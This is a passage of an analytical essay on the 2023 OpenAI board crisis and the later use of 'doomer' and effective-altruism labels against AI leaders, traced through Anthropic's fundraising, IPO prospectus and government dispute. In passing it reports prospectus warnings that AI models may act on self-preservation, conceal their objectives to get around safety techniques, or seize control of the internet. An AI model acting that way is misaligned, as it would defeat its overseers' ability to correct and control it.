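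Marc Andreessen, who had compared slowing AI to murder in a manifesto a month earlier, posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon. He also reposted a thread that originated with Matt Parlmer, head of the Michigan company General Fabrication. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot [their] shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that everybody was now ready to "bounce [them] out of polite sane person company". Lichtenberg (2023) collected these posts on Sunday in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*.

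The owner of Beff Jezos, the leading e/acc account, replied to Parlmer that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." Forbes soon identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing engineer. Verdon predicted that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again and told his followers, "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined."

These two posts come closer to stigma, in Link and Phelan's sense, than anything Khosla wrote. Parlmer wanted to exclude a whole class of people from respectable company. Verdon wanted founders to choose directors by their affiliation, which would keep people off boards regardless of what they had done themselves. Neither could enforce this, but Andreessen controlled a great deal of money that founders wanted, so his repost mattered more than the original, though a repost is not a funding decision. Garry Tan, the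 head of the startup investor Y Combinator, was another prominent supporter of e/acc.

Other investors mostly wanted control of the company. David Sacks, a venture capitalist close to Musk, demanded that Altman get his job back and that "founders and investors who have skin in the game" replace the directors. He also wanted OpenAI to become an ordinary corporation, with shares for Musk in return for his early donations. These demands would have made sense whatever the directors thought about AI risk, but Lichtenberg described Sacks as speaking for a Silicon Valley tired of doomers. Lichtenberg also wrote that Musk "surprisingly" led the doomers' ranks, in which case Sacks was asking for a large stake in OpenAI for their leader.

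### One label for many people

Musk's place in that article shows how loosely people used the word. Brian Armstrong had already treated effective altruists, "decels" and safety researchers as one group. The fullest version of this view appeared on Monday 20 November in Infonomena's essay *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, on a technology policy blog.

The essay described a "bizarre class of people" known as "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" or "effective altruists". It acknowledged that these groups did not overlap completely and that the label did not fit every director, but attributed the same faults to all of them, including grandiosity, catastrophism and detachment from reality. One sentence listed White House limits on computing, the firing of Altman and air strikes on data centres together as things the movement supposedly needed, which would have made it hard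 for a reader to reject only the air strikes.

The author's one good piece of evidence was that Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, had written in September that he favoured slowing AI down from a speed of 10 to "a 1-2". "Decel" was therefore a fair description of Shear, but not of the directors, who had agreed to his condition that OpenAI keep selling its models.

Altman himself seems to have believed at least part of the EA-coup account. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage posted by a reader of the essay, that he thought people "overly concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism" had taken over the board. But nobody had taken it over; the two effective altruists' share of the votes had grown only because other directors left.

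The accelerationist label was applied just as loosely. A source told The Free Press that almost all of the employees who had threatened to quit were of the e/acc mindset. Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who feared a move to Microsoft, plainly was not, and an OpenAI engineer who posts as chelseavoss (2023) apparently was not either. The engineer wrote on 21 November that OpenAI had hired them in 2019 to work on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and that Altman and Brockman had since earned their trust "over and over and over again". Dividing OpenAI into doomers and accelerationists left out people who feared misaligned AI and wanted Altman back.

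The label could harm people outside OpenAI. The Gazelle's *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023), a student newspaper editorial, warned on 29 November that the affair would paint all AI safety research with "the same negative brush". It also accused accelerationists of portraying supporters of AI safety as weak and effeminate. But the editorial itself applied the label too broadly, saying that "many members" of the board were effective altruists when two were.

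### Religions and cults

Others used harsher language that week than Khosla's "religion". In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, published in his technology newsletter Pirate Wires, Solana wrote that "decel cult members" had hacked the nonprofit to save the world from a demon promised in their sacred blog posts. He called the directors a "board from atheist hell". Verdon had repeatedly called EA a "death cult".

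Besides the insults, Solana argued that money could not explain what the directors did, because they owned no shares. He thought that people in a small, insular group who have no financial motive seek the respect of other members, and that among people who fear AI the most respected is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the main website of the "rationalist" movement, which tries to reason better about beliefs and decisions and overlaps with EA. Solana's general point is sensible. Directors do care what their friends think, and a board whose members all have the same friends can be very confident in bad decisions.

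Solana's evidence about this board is much weaker. He took Yudkowsky's commenting on the firing as a sign that Yudkowsky might have influence over the directors. When Yudkowsky denied having any, Solana called the denial "suspicious" because nobody had asked for it. If a comment and a denial both count as evidence of influence, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against it.

Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI*, an otherwise careful account from 18 December, has the same problem in a calmer form. It reported that both Shear and Microsoft had denied that the firing was about safety, but then listed those denials, along with Sutskever's known worries and the earlier split that produced Anthropic, among the reasons why it was "not reckless" to believe that safety was the cause. Sutskever's worries are some evidence for that belief, but the denials should have counted against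 it.

Writers outside venture capital circles also made the religious comparison. *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* used it in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, and the political scientist Henry Farrell used it in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (2023), on the academic blog Crooked Timber. Farrell called the saga "a fight between God and Money". He traced the fear of superintelligent machines from science fiction to Yudkowsky's followers through the idea of a "singularity", a point after which machines improve so fast that nobody can predict the future. He added that most people working on existential risk are probably not true believers.

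Two readers' replies to Farrell show where the comparison with Scientology fails. One found it plausible that something smarter than people, with different aims, could be dangerous, and asked Farrell why he rejected this idea "separate from its proponents". That is the right question, since a belief can have a silly history and still be true. The other reader, Bill Benzon, had followed LessWrong for about a decade and found much of it mind-boggling, but he pointed out that the rationalists have no church, no hierarchy and little means of coercion. He had also seen members criticize Yudkowsky bluntly on the site, while Scientology does not generally host criticism of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard.

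By then almost everyone in the dispute had called someone else a cult. David Gerard's blog *Pivot to AI* applied the word to both OpenAI and EA. City A.M.'s *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI's Sam Altman* applied it to both EA and its opponents, and counted President Biden and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, among the "decels". One businessman called e/acc a cult, and Verdon himself described it as a "meta-religion". Because the label was applied to every side, it was no help in judging who was right, but it hurt EA more than the others because only EA had just lost a boardroom fight.

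### FTX and the botched firing

Infonomena also presented "Covid, FTX, and now OpenAI" as disasters caused by people who had set out to prevent disasters. It blamed the pandemic on research meant to prevent pandemics, stating as fact a theory that scientists still dispute. Roberts had already linked FTX and OpenAI in a headline that morning. The comparison encourages readers to judge two directors by what they know about Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, although nobody accused the directors of stealing anything.

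FTX is also an awkward example for anyone who agreed with Khosla that the benefits of good founders "far outweigh the risks of bad ones". *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) reported that by Saturday other Silicon Valley leaders were comparing the firing with Apple's removal of Steve Jobs. If FTX has a lesson for OpenAI, it is probably that somebody should be able to fire the founder. Bankman-Fried was a founder too, and Obsolete observed that FTX had "essentially no institutional safeguards" and a culture of hero worship around him.

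The directors' clumsiness gave their critics a stronger argument because it was real. Solana summarized Lightcap's note to staff as "Sam was a bad texter so we altered the course of human history". The joke suggested that people who fear AI will wreck a company over nothing.

Bad execution can be a reason to doubt the ideas behind it. People who ask others to trust their forecasts about superintelligent machines should be good at forecasting, and these directors failed to foresee what 770 employees would do over a weekend. It is reasonable to trust their practical judgement less after that. But the argument that AI could be misaligned did not come from the directors and does not rely on their judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, who had no part in the firing, had already given the same warning.

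### The best case against the directors

Apart from the insults, the critics had a serious argument. Someone who believes that humanity's survival is at risk can justify sacrificing almost anything to reduce that risk, including the company, its employees' savings and its customers' plans, because these losses look small beside extinction. Such a person also has a reason to discount objections, since the objectors may not understand the danger.

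Some evidence supports the accelerationists' view. Dodds reported that Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, enforced by military force, and has argued that even nuclear war would be less dangerous than uncontrolled superintelligence. Toner had told executives that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. The directors also misjudged the consequences of firing Altman so badly that they damaged their own cause. They had the legal power to supervise him, but by the end of the weekend they had handed most of their seats to people he could work with.

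People who shared the directors' fears made a similar complaint. On 2 December, in a comment on *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023), the computer scientist Wei Dai accused EA of trying to "play politics" with Altman. He said the movement gave Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good reason to trust him, and mostly refrained from criticizing him before the board sprang a surprise attack on him. Dai's complaint is more damaging than Solana's because it does not require anyone to be a fanatic, only that people accommodated Altman too much for years and then acted too suddenly.

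One good reply to the argument about extreme means is that the directors used an ordinary board power, which Altman had advertised as a safeguard, and the evidence suggests they used it because they distrusted him. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had "played little role", and that the directors mainly feared Altman was gathering power and escaping oversight. If they had been willing to sacrifice the company for humanity, they could have refused to reinstate him, since nobody could legally remove them, but they gave in after five days.

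Accelerationists were also sure that they were saving lives. Verdon wrote, "Acceleration or death are the only two options." If huge stakes corrupt judgement, that applies to investors who believe that delay kills people as well as to directors who believe that haste might. Citation Needed made this point against both movements, arguing that each can justify "nearly any course of action" its followers already want to take.

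Solana was also somewhat suspicious of his own side. He noticed how quickly the industry had settled on one opinion, asked whether this was "our own cult, perhaps", and wondered why people who love startups were cheering for Microsoft to absorb one. He still thought AI was probably better off with a giant corporation than with OpenAI's directors.

### Critics of both camps

Several writers thought the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists left out most of what mattered. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former rationalist, told Dodds it was a "family dispute" between two camps that both expect godlike machines. Torres wanted more attention to biased algorithms, discrimination and the environmental cost of AI. Citation Needed argued that there are "far more than two sides", and recommended researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the harms of existing systems. Farrell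 thought slowing AI down was good, but that the people who had tried to do so had "weird reasons" and would not solve the problems AI actually causes.

These criticisms protected researchers who work on algorithmic discrimination from the label, because those researchers could truthfully say they had nothing to do with effective altruism. The criticisms did little for people who worry about misaligned AI, whom Farrell and Citation Needed found about as strange as the venture capitalists did. Farrell also accepted that fear of AI lay behind the firing, relying on early reports in The New York Times and the Financial Times. Writers who despised Andreessen therefore passed the EA-coup account on to readers who despised him too.

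Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety research company, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety both told Dodds in interviews that they rejected the choice between present harms and future ones. Hendrycks also responded in kind to the attacks on his side. He described e/acc as a "balm" for highly paid researchers whose work will put people out of jobs, which is a theory about their motives and doesn't address their arguments.

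Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described the outcome as a victory for effective accelerationists and the nonprofit as "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people", including Khosla. Investors did exert pressure, as their talk of lawsuits and write-downs shows. But a conspiracy of the rich explains the staff letter no better than an EA conspiracy explains Sutskever's memo. The article was also wrong that the entire board had gone, since D'Angelo stayed.

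Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, borrowed the accelerationists' vocabulary to propose "defensive accelerationism", which means building protective technologies faster instead of slowing everything down. His examples included prediction markets and software that finds points of agreement between people who usually disagree, both meant to help the public tell truth from AI-generated persuasion. *AISN #27*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, recommended the idea and suggested that a goal of building things might inspire scientists and chief executives. The same organisation, which six months earlier had asked leading AI executives to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, was now promoting an unusually cautious kind of accelerationism.

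### Old phrases and new ones

Much of that week's language was already in use. Newcomer had remarked to Hoffman on 15 November that there was "almost like a backlash" to existential risk. The charge of infiltration was older. In October, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) had made it against EA-funded policy advisers in Washington. That blog, a critic of finance and large corporations, suspected the advisers of serving Silicon Valley, while Verdon accused the same movement of subverting Silicon Valley.

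| Phrase or charge | Before 17 November 2023 | During and after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| "Doomer" and "decel" | Common in e/acc circles online | "Doomers" in a headline line of *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* on 19 November; Fortune explained the word to business readers on 12 December |
| Existential risk is "nonsensical" | Khosla on stage, 15 November | Khosla's article, 20 November |
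| Effective altruists "infiltrate" institutions | Naked Capitalism, October, about Washington | Verdon, about company boards |
| An "EA coup" | No event to describe | Armstrong and, reportedly, Lehane |
| Nobody will trust doomers again | A prediction without an occasion | Parlmer and Verdon, by 19 November |

The last two rows show what the crisis added to the accelerationists' case. Before it, an accelerationist who called doomers dangerous had to argue that their advice would slow down useful technology, and the listener could disagree. Afterwards he could point to a company that had nearly collapsed in five days. Khosla expressed almost the same opinion on 15 and 20 November, but by the 20th he had an example that any investor could understand. In November 2025 Sacks was still attacking Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk, calling it "propaganda money" (Fortune, 2025).

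## What talk of misaligned AI cost company leaders

On Wednesday 22 November 2023, after Altman had agreed to return, Aidan Gomez, the head of OpenAI's rival Cohere, criticized effective altruism in a message to his staff. Cohere is a Toronto startup that builds language models for businesses. Gomez accused the movement of "self righteousness" and called it dogmatic, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere’s CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023). He wrote that people who think they are uniquely qualified to save humanity "tend to be willing to take extreme actions towards that end", and that Cohere was not "distracted by fantastic stories about doomsdays and terminators".

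Other chief executives attacked EA at about the same time, including Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify (Brownell, 2023, *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal*). But Gomez ran an AI company, so his letter is the clearest early sign that worrying about misaligned AI might have become damaging for leaders in that industry. How much it proves depends on what he thought before the crisis.

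### An old sceptic with a new example

Gomez had dismissed the danger in June 2023, about two weeks after other AI executives signed the extinction statement. He told the Financial Times that debating extinction by a superintelligent machine was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he considered a takeover by such a machine exceptionally improbable. He preferred to talk about bots that fake a public consensus on social media, and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. He hoped the public would take "fantastical stories" about AI with a grain of salt, and he used almost the same phrase in his November letter.

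In June, Gomez had disputed a prediction and suggested other dangers to worry about, which is ordinary disagreement. In November he instead attacked the people who believe the prediction, writing about what sort of people they are and what they are liable to do. In Link and Phelan's account of stigma, this would be the step in which people tie a label to a bad trait.

Gomez also had a commercial reason to write. Some of OpenAI's worried customers had approached Cohere that weekend. In the same letter, he criticized AI startups that take money from cloud providers "with strings attached", a description that fits OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Cohere's employees could tell worried customers that their company had neither a zealous board nor a powerful backer.

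Gomez gave up nothing by writing the letter, because he had never shared the concern. The letter shows that the head of an AI company thought he could safely attack EA, and perhaps gain by it, but not that anyone suffered for fearing misaligned AI. A Cohere employee who did fear it may have decided to keep quiet, but that is a guess. Gomez was still making much the same complaint the following March, according to AP's *Tired of AI doomsday tropes* (2024).

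### The Amodeis and the label

Dario Amodei's case is a better test because he worried about misaligned AI both before and after the crisis. In July 2025, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2025). His father had died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time. Three or four years later, they could cure roughly 95% of patients. Amodei said that because of this, he understood the harm of delaying a useful technology better than almost anyone.

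Amodei used the accelerationists' own argument, that slow progress kills people, against them. He said that some people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter did not seem to care about the benefits of AI, and that they "completely lack any moral credibility" when they call him a doomer. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the self-described optimists and accelerationists around Marc Andreessen.

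In the usual sense of the word, though, Amodei is a doomer. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). He avoids the label by defining it more narrowly. He told Kantrowitz that the real doomers are people who say they know there is no way to build AI safely, and he called their arguments "gobbledygook". In the same answer, he said it made sense to him that AI models carry dangers, including dangers to "humanity as a whole". He also said that if models became much more powerful and alignment methods did not improve, he would tell everyone to stop building them.

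Amodei was also carefully mixing reassurance with warnings before the crisis, so he did not learn to do so from it. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he advised people not to "freak out about" existential risk because it was not going to happen tomorrow, though it lay at the end of the path that AI was on.

In a 38-page essay in January 2026, Anthropic's CEO again combined criticism of "doomerism" with a warning about AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he disliked doomerism, which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often came in exaggerated language. He also wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it.

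His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, distanced herself from EA rather than from the word "doomer". In 2025 she told a WIRED journalist, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She added that the term seemed a bit outdated to her. Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the same journalist that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

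Daniela Amodei's answer is hard to take entirely at face value, because she knew more about effective altruism than it suggested. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, led Open Philanthropy and once sat on OpenAI's board. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety. The company did not announce this, and Fortune (2025) confirmed it with a spokesperson after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Amodei may well not think of herself as an effective altruist, since plenty of people don't share their spouse's affiliations.

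Her answer shows that Anthropic avoided the name "effective altruism" while hiring one of the best-known people associated with it. If its leaders had thought the association itself was too dangerous, they presumably would not have hired Karnofsky.

It is also unclear whether the OpenAI crisis influenced her answer. FTX gave Anthropic a more direct reason to keep its distance, because Sam Bankman-Fried had invested in the company. Dario Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had met Bankman-Fried four or five times and had heard he was hard to work with, so he gave him non-voting shares and no board seat. Bankman-Fried had appealed to him as an investor partly because of his interest in AI safety, so concern about misaligned AI had helped Anthropic raise money before it caused embarrassment.

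### Avoiding a word and avoiding a subject

Both Amodeis avoided a label. A leader can also describe the same danger in milder or more technical terms, or stop mentioning it. People easily confuse these three responses. An executive who says "I'm not a doomer, but this could kill us" is still warning the public about the danger. Talking only about jobs and cybercrime leaves that warning out, even if the executive never publicly disowns a label.

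Vocabulary is hard to interpret as a sign of stigma, because people change their words for many reasons. Dario Amodei avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" in public. He told Kantrowitz that they are "totally meaningless" and sound like marketing, which would be a reason to drop them even if Altman had never been fired. His avoidance of the terms is therefore not clear evidence that he is trying not to sound like a doomer.

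The most revealing document is the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. Prospectuses must list the risks to the business. After an Anthropic researcher quit in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* raised the question of how the company's lawyers would word that risk, and included a parody in which management could not guarantee that its products would not bring down civilization.

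Anthropic's real text was not so far from the parody. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might act harmfully on their own because of misalignment or self-preserving behaviour. It said models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX, although many of those pages dealt with ordinary matters such as keeping key staff.

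Mowshowitz (2026), who was already worried about AI, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment problems mostly as everyday ones. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

Nolan and Mowshowitz can both be right, since she compared the prospectus with other companies' and he compared it with what Anthropic's leaders believe. This evidence suggests that Anthropic softened its wording but still discussed extinction. But a prospectus is an unusual sample of how people talk, because its wording may also reflect legal and financial concerns that have little to do with effective altruism. Lawyers had reason to insist on including extinction, since a company that leaves out a risk its managers believe in may face shareholder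 lawsuits. The bankers probably didn't want it on the first page.

Altman, whose tone did change, is a harder case than Amodei.

### Where a cost would show

If the doomer label hurt executives, someone must have treated them worse because of it. Executives depend on several groups of people who could have done so, and each group would leave different evidence.

| Who could impose a cost | Evidence that would show it |
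|---|---|
| Investors | A refusal to invest, or worse terms, because of a leader's warnings |
| Recruits | Candidates who declined jobs, or staff who left, for that reason |
| Customers | Contracts that buyers cancelled or delayed for that reason |
| Boards | A company that removed or passed over a director for fearing misaligned AI |
| The press | Coverage that used the label or EA to dismiss a leader's argument |
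| Government | Officials who withdrew contracts, access or equal treatment because of what a leader said |

Amodei told Kantrowitz that he kept speaking up despite "the risk that it has to the company", and that US officials and the heads of far larger companies attacked him for it. One of them was Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. In Kantrowitz's paraphrase, Huang had said that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

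His testimony is first-hand, but he had an interest in appearing brave. The positions he said had upset officials were also mostly about policy. He had opposed a moratorium on AI regulation, supported limits on selling chips to China and talked about AI's economic effects. Nvidia sells chips, so Huang had a reason to resent him that was unrelated to anyone's view of misaligned AI.

### Investors kept paying

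Anthropic's fundraising is the strongest evidence that talk of misaligned AI did not hurt company leaders. According to Amodei, the company had raised "mere hundreds of millions" of dollars by 2022 and a little under $20 billion by July 2025. Mowshowitz put the total at $141 billion by October 2026.

Anthropic's warnings grew louder as the sums involved grew. In June 2026, days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its competitors agreed and the deal could be enforced. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at the time at $965 billion. Some weeks before the prospectus came out, Amodei argued in an essay for slowing the most advanced models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In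 September, Ortutay reported, Amodei also warned that AI might be only six to twelve months away from directing a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet.

Some people on social media suggested that Anthropic might want to postpone its share sale. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, heard from several sources that it would probably still happen that year, and judged that investors were as afraid of missing out as they had been the week before. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, almost exactly three years after the board crisis, and closed that day 17% above the offer price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

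These investors clearly did not think that talking about extinction made a chief executive unfit to run a company, but they were not investing because of the warnings either. In the pitch Amodei described to Kantrowitz, Anthropic could do for $100 million what its competitors did for $1 billion, and its revenue had grown tenfold each year. With growth like that, an investor could think his fears were silly and still buy the shares. Investors might have paid even more for the same company under a more cheerful leader, but nobody can observe that price.

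A cynical investor might even have liked the warnings. Primack pointed out that slower development could reduce Anthropic's spending on computers, and that anyone who suspects the company of using safety rules to keep out competitors should want to own its stock.

Gomez's experience makes it even harder to argue that investors chose founders by their views on doom. Fortune (2024) reported that his company, Cohere, raised $500 million at a $5.5 billion valuation in July 2024 and laid off about 20 people the day after the news came out. Seven months later, Anthropic was worth $60 billion. The companies differ in too many ways for this to show that warnings attract money, but nothing in Cohere's fundraising suggests that sceptics had a large advantage with investors. Sutskever also named his next company Safe Superintelligence, which suggests he didn't expect the subject to frighten investors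 away.

In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that not all of Anthropic's investors were pleased with Amodei's hard line in a dispute with the Pentagon, and that two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, had contacted other investors to look for a solution. His principles in the dispute were about what the military could do with Anthropic's models, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A leader could hold those principles without being concerned about misaligned AI.

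All of this evidence comes from people who succeeded. The financial press would not report on a founder with no revenue who talked about loss of control at a first meeting and never heard back from the investor. Link and Phelan stressed that stigma works through power, and Amodei had plenty of it. An unknown founder may have been harmed in ways that Amodei was not. Verdon advised startups to choose "e/acc-friendly" directors, and startups are where it would be hardest to detect whether anybody followed that advice.

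### Recruits and customers

Anthropic's concern about AI seems to have helped it hire. When Mark Zuckerberg offered AI researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta in 2025, far fewer left Anthropic than left other companies, Amodei told Kantrowitz. Some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. Amodei attributed this to their belief in the mission. He has an interest in saying so, and Anthropic's shares were rising fast, which also gave people a reason to stay. The State of AI, a little-known website, describes a researcher named Coxon who joined because of the company's reputation for safety.

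A company with such a reputation risks losing staff who think it is not cautious enough. The researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 objected to the gamble AI companies were taking, not to hearing too much about risk.

Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reported that the company, then valued at $183 billion, was winning over big businesses as customers with help from its emphasis on safety. Daniela Amodei argued on stage in December 2025 that pointing out AI's dangers is good for business, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, although David Sacks, by then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the company of fear-mongering.

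However, "safe" can mean either reliable or unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A bank that buys a safe model wants one that does not leak its customers' data or invent figures. It need not care whether the supplier's chief executive expects a one-in-five chance of human extinction. Anthropic may therefore have profited from its reputation for reliable products while its warnings about misaligned AI made no difference to buyers, though there is no sign that the warnings drove buyers away.

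The State of AI went further and argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because its willingness to name the danger was part of its brand. Bloomberg reported that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or hyping its products by calling them dangerous. This charge hurts Anthropic, because people who accept it will hear every warning as an advertisement. But people who make the charge doubt that Amodei is frightened at all, which is nearly the reverse of calling him a doomer for being too frightened.

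### Boards and the press

Toner and McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board after firing a popular chief executive without explaining why, so the clearest apparent penalty for talk of misaligned AI has another possible explanation. Showing that fear of misaligned AI now keeps people off boards would require an example of a company that turned down a suitable candidate because of it. Campbell's complaint that the new directors had less safety experience is consistent with such exclusion, but OpenAI had many other reasons to want experienced businesspeople in 2023.

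Anthropic gives safety experts more formal power than OpenAI's investors would probably have tolerated after the crisis. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company, and whose intended expertise includes AI safety, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Investors had some protection, since the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz noted. He also thought the trust looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Even so, investors put up $81.3 billion knowing that shareholders would not fully control the board, three years after a board of that kind had nearly destroyed OpenAI.

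The old association survives in the press. In February, Orlowski (2026) attacked the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*. The subheading called the constitution a product of the "misanthropic, ultra-utilitarian Effective Altruism agenda". Orlowski was responding to a newspaper profile of Askell. He said she had committed no "howlers", but he objected to the movement he saw behind her, which he said had been "well hidden" until then.

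This is stigma by association, as Goffman described it. Askell had said a year earlier that EA was not a theme at Anthropic, but that did not prevent it. The disavowals may have made things worse, because a company that plays down its links to EA can seem to be hiding them, as OpenAI seemed to be in 2023. But Orlowski's article is one opinion piece, and there is no evidence that Anthropic lost a customer or an employee because of it.

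### Government

The best-documented losses came from the US government. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

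The contract at stake was reportedly worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so the direct loss was small. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the case ended, and could lead other customers to delay or avoid buying its products.

Anthropic also described its leaders' opinions as a risk in its IPO filing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quoted the company as saying that "statements by our executives" and its public positions had attracted criticism from influential politicians. Anthropic listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It did not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". It said it expected to keep speaking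 out about AI policy.

The criticism and the loss of federal business did happen, but the investigations and visa problems are possibilities that Anthropic's lawyers foresaw. Lawyers list such risks freely because it is safer for a company to warn of too much than too little. Still, Anthropic told investors in a legal document that its leaders' public positions on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" against it.

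The government's punishment of Anthropic is much harder to trace back to the OpenAI board crisis. It began more than two years later, in a quarrel over surveillance and weapons. The politicians who disliked Anthropic could already complain about its positions on regulation and chip exports.

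## How the doomer label was used in fights over AI law

Opponents of AI regulation hardly ever mentioned the OpenAI board crisis in the fight over a California safety bill in 2024, the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic in 2025, or the congressional elections of 2026. They did talk about doomers and effective altruists, especially in 2024, and could easily have argued that the people who nearly destroyed OpenAI in five days now wanted to write the law.

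Accelerationists already used the word "doomer" before the crisis, so someone who says "doomer" is not necessarily thinking of it. People also complained before the firing that effective altruists were buying influence over lawmakers.

### Who pays the advisers

On 13 October 2023, five weeks before the board acted, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Politico said the network was pushing officials to put "AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda", and that this might crowd out other worries and benefit the big AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert. A week later, Matsakis's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) described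 several well-funded new groups, most of them linked to EA, some of which wanted limits on the development of advanced models.

This complaint is about lobbying, and it is reasonable to raise regardless of one's views on AI risk, because the public has an interest in knowing who pays the people who advise Congress. Critics could repeat it in 2024 and 2025 without relying on the events at OpenAI.

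### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to check these models for catastrophic dangers before release and be able to shut down any still in their possession. If a developer neglected these precautions and a catastrophe followed, the state attorney general could have sued, according to Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

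Wiener published an outline of the bill in September 2023, two months before the board crisis, so the crisis did not prompt it. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill. California's Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024.

Andreessen Horowitz was among the bill's loudest opponents. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, described the safety concerns behind the bill as "largely science fiction and theoretical" and told founders to call their representatives. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. Neither text mentions doomers or effective altruism.

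Another partner, Martin Casado, was blunter on the podcast episode *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, which his colleague Sriram Krishnan published in late August. Casado traced the bill to billionaires' money and a "Doomer line" of thought going back to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. He said the bill's backers were tied to effective altruism and "believe they know better than we do". Krishnan, who said he disliked the bill, called their outlook a "minor extremist school of thought" that had almost become law.

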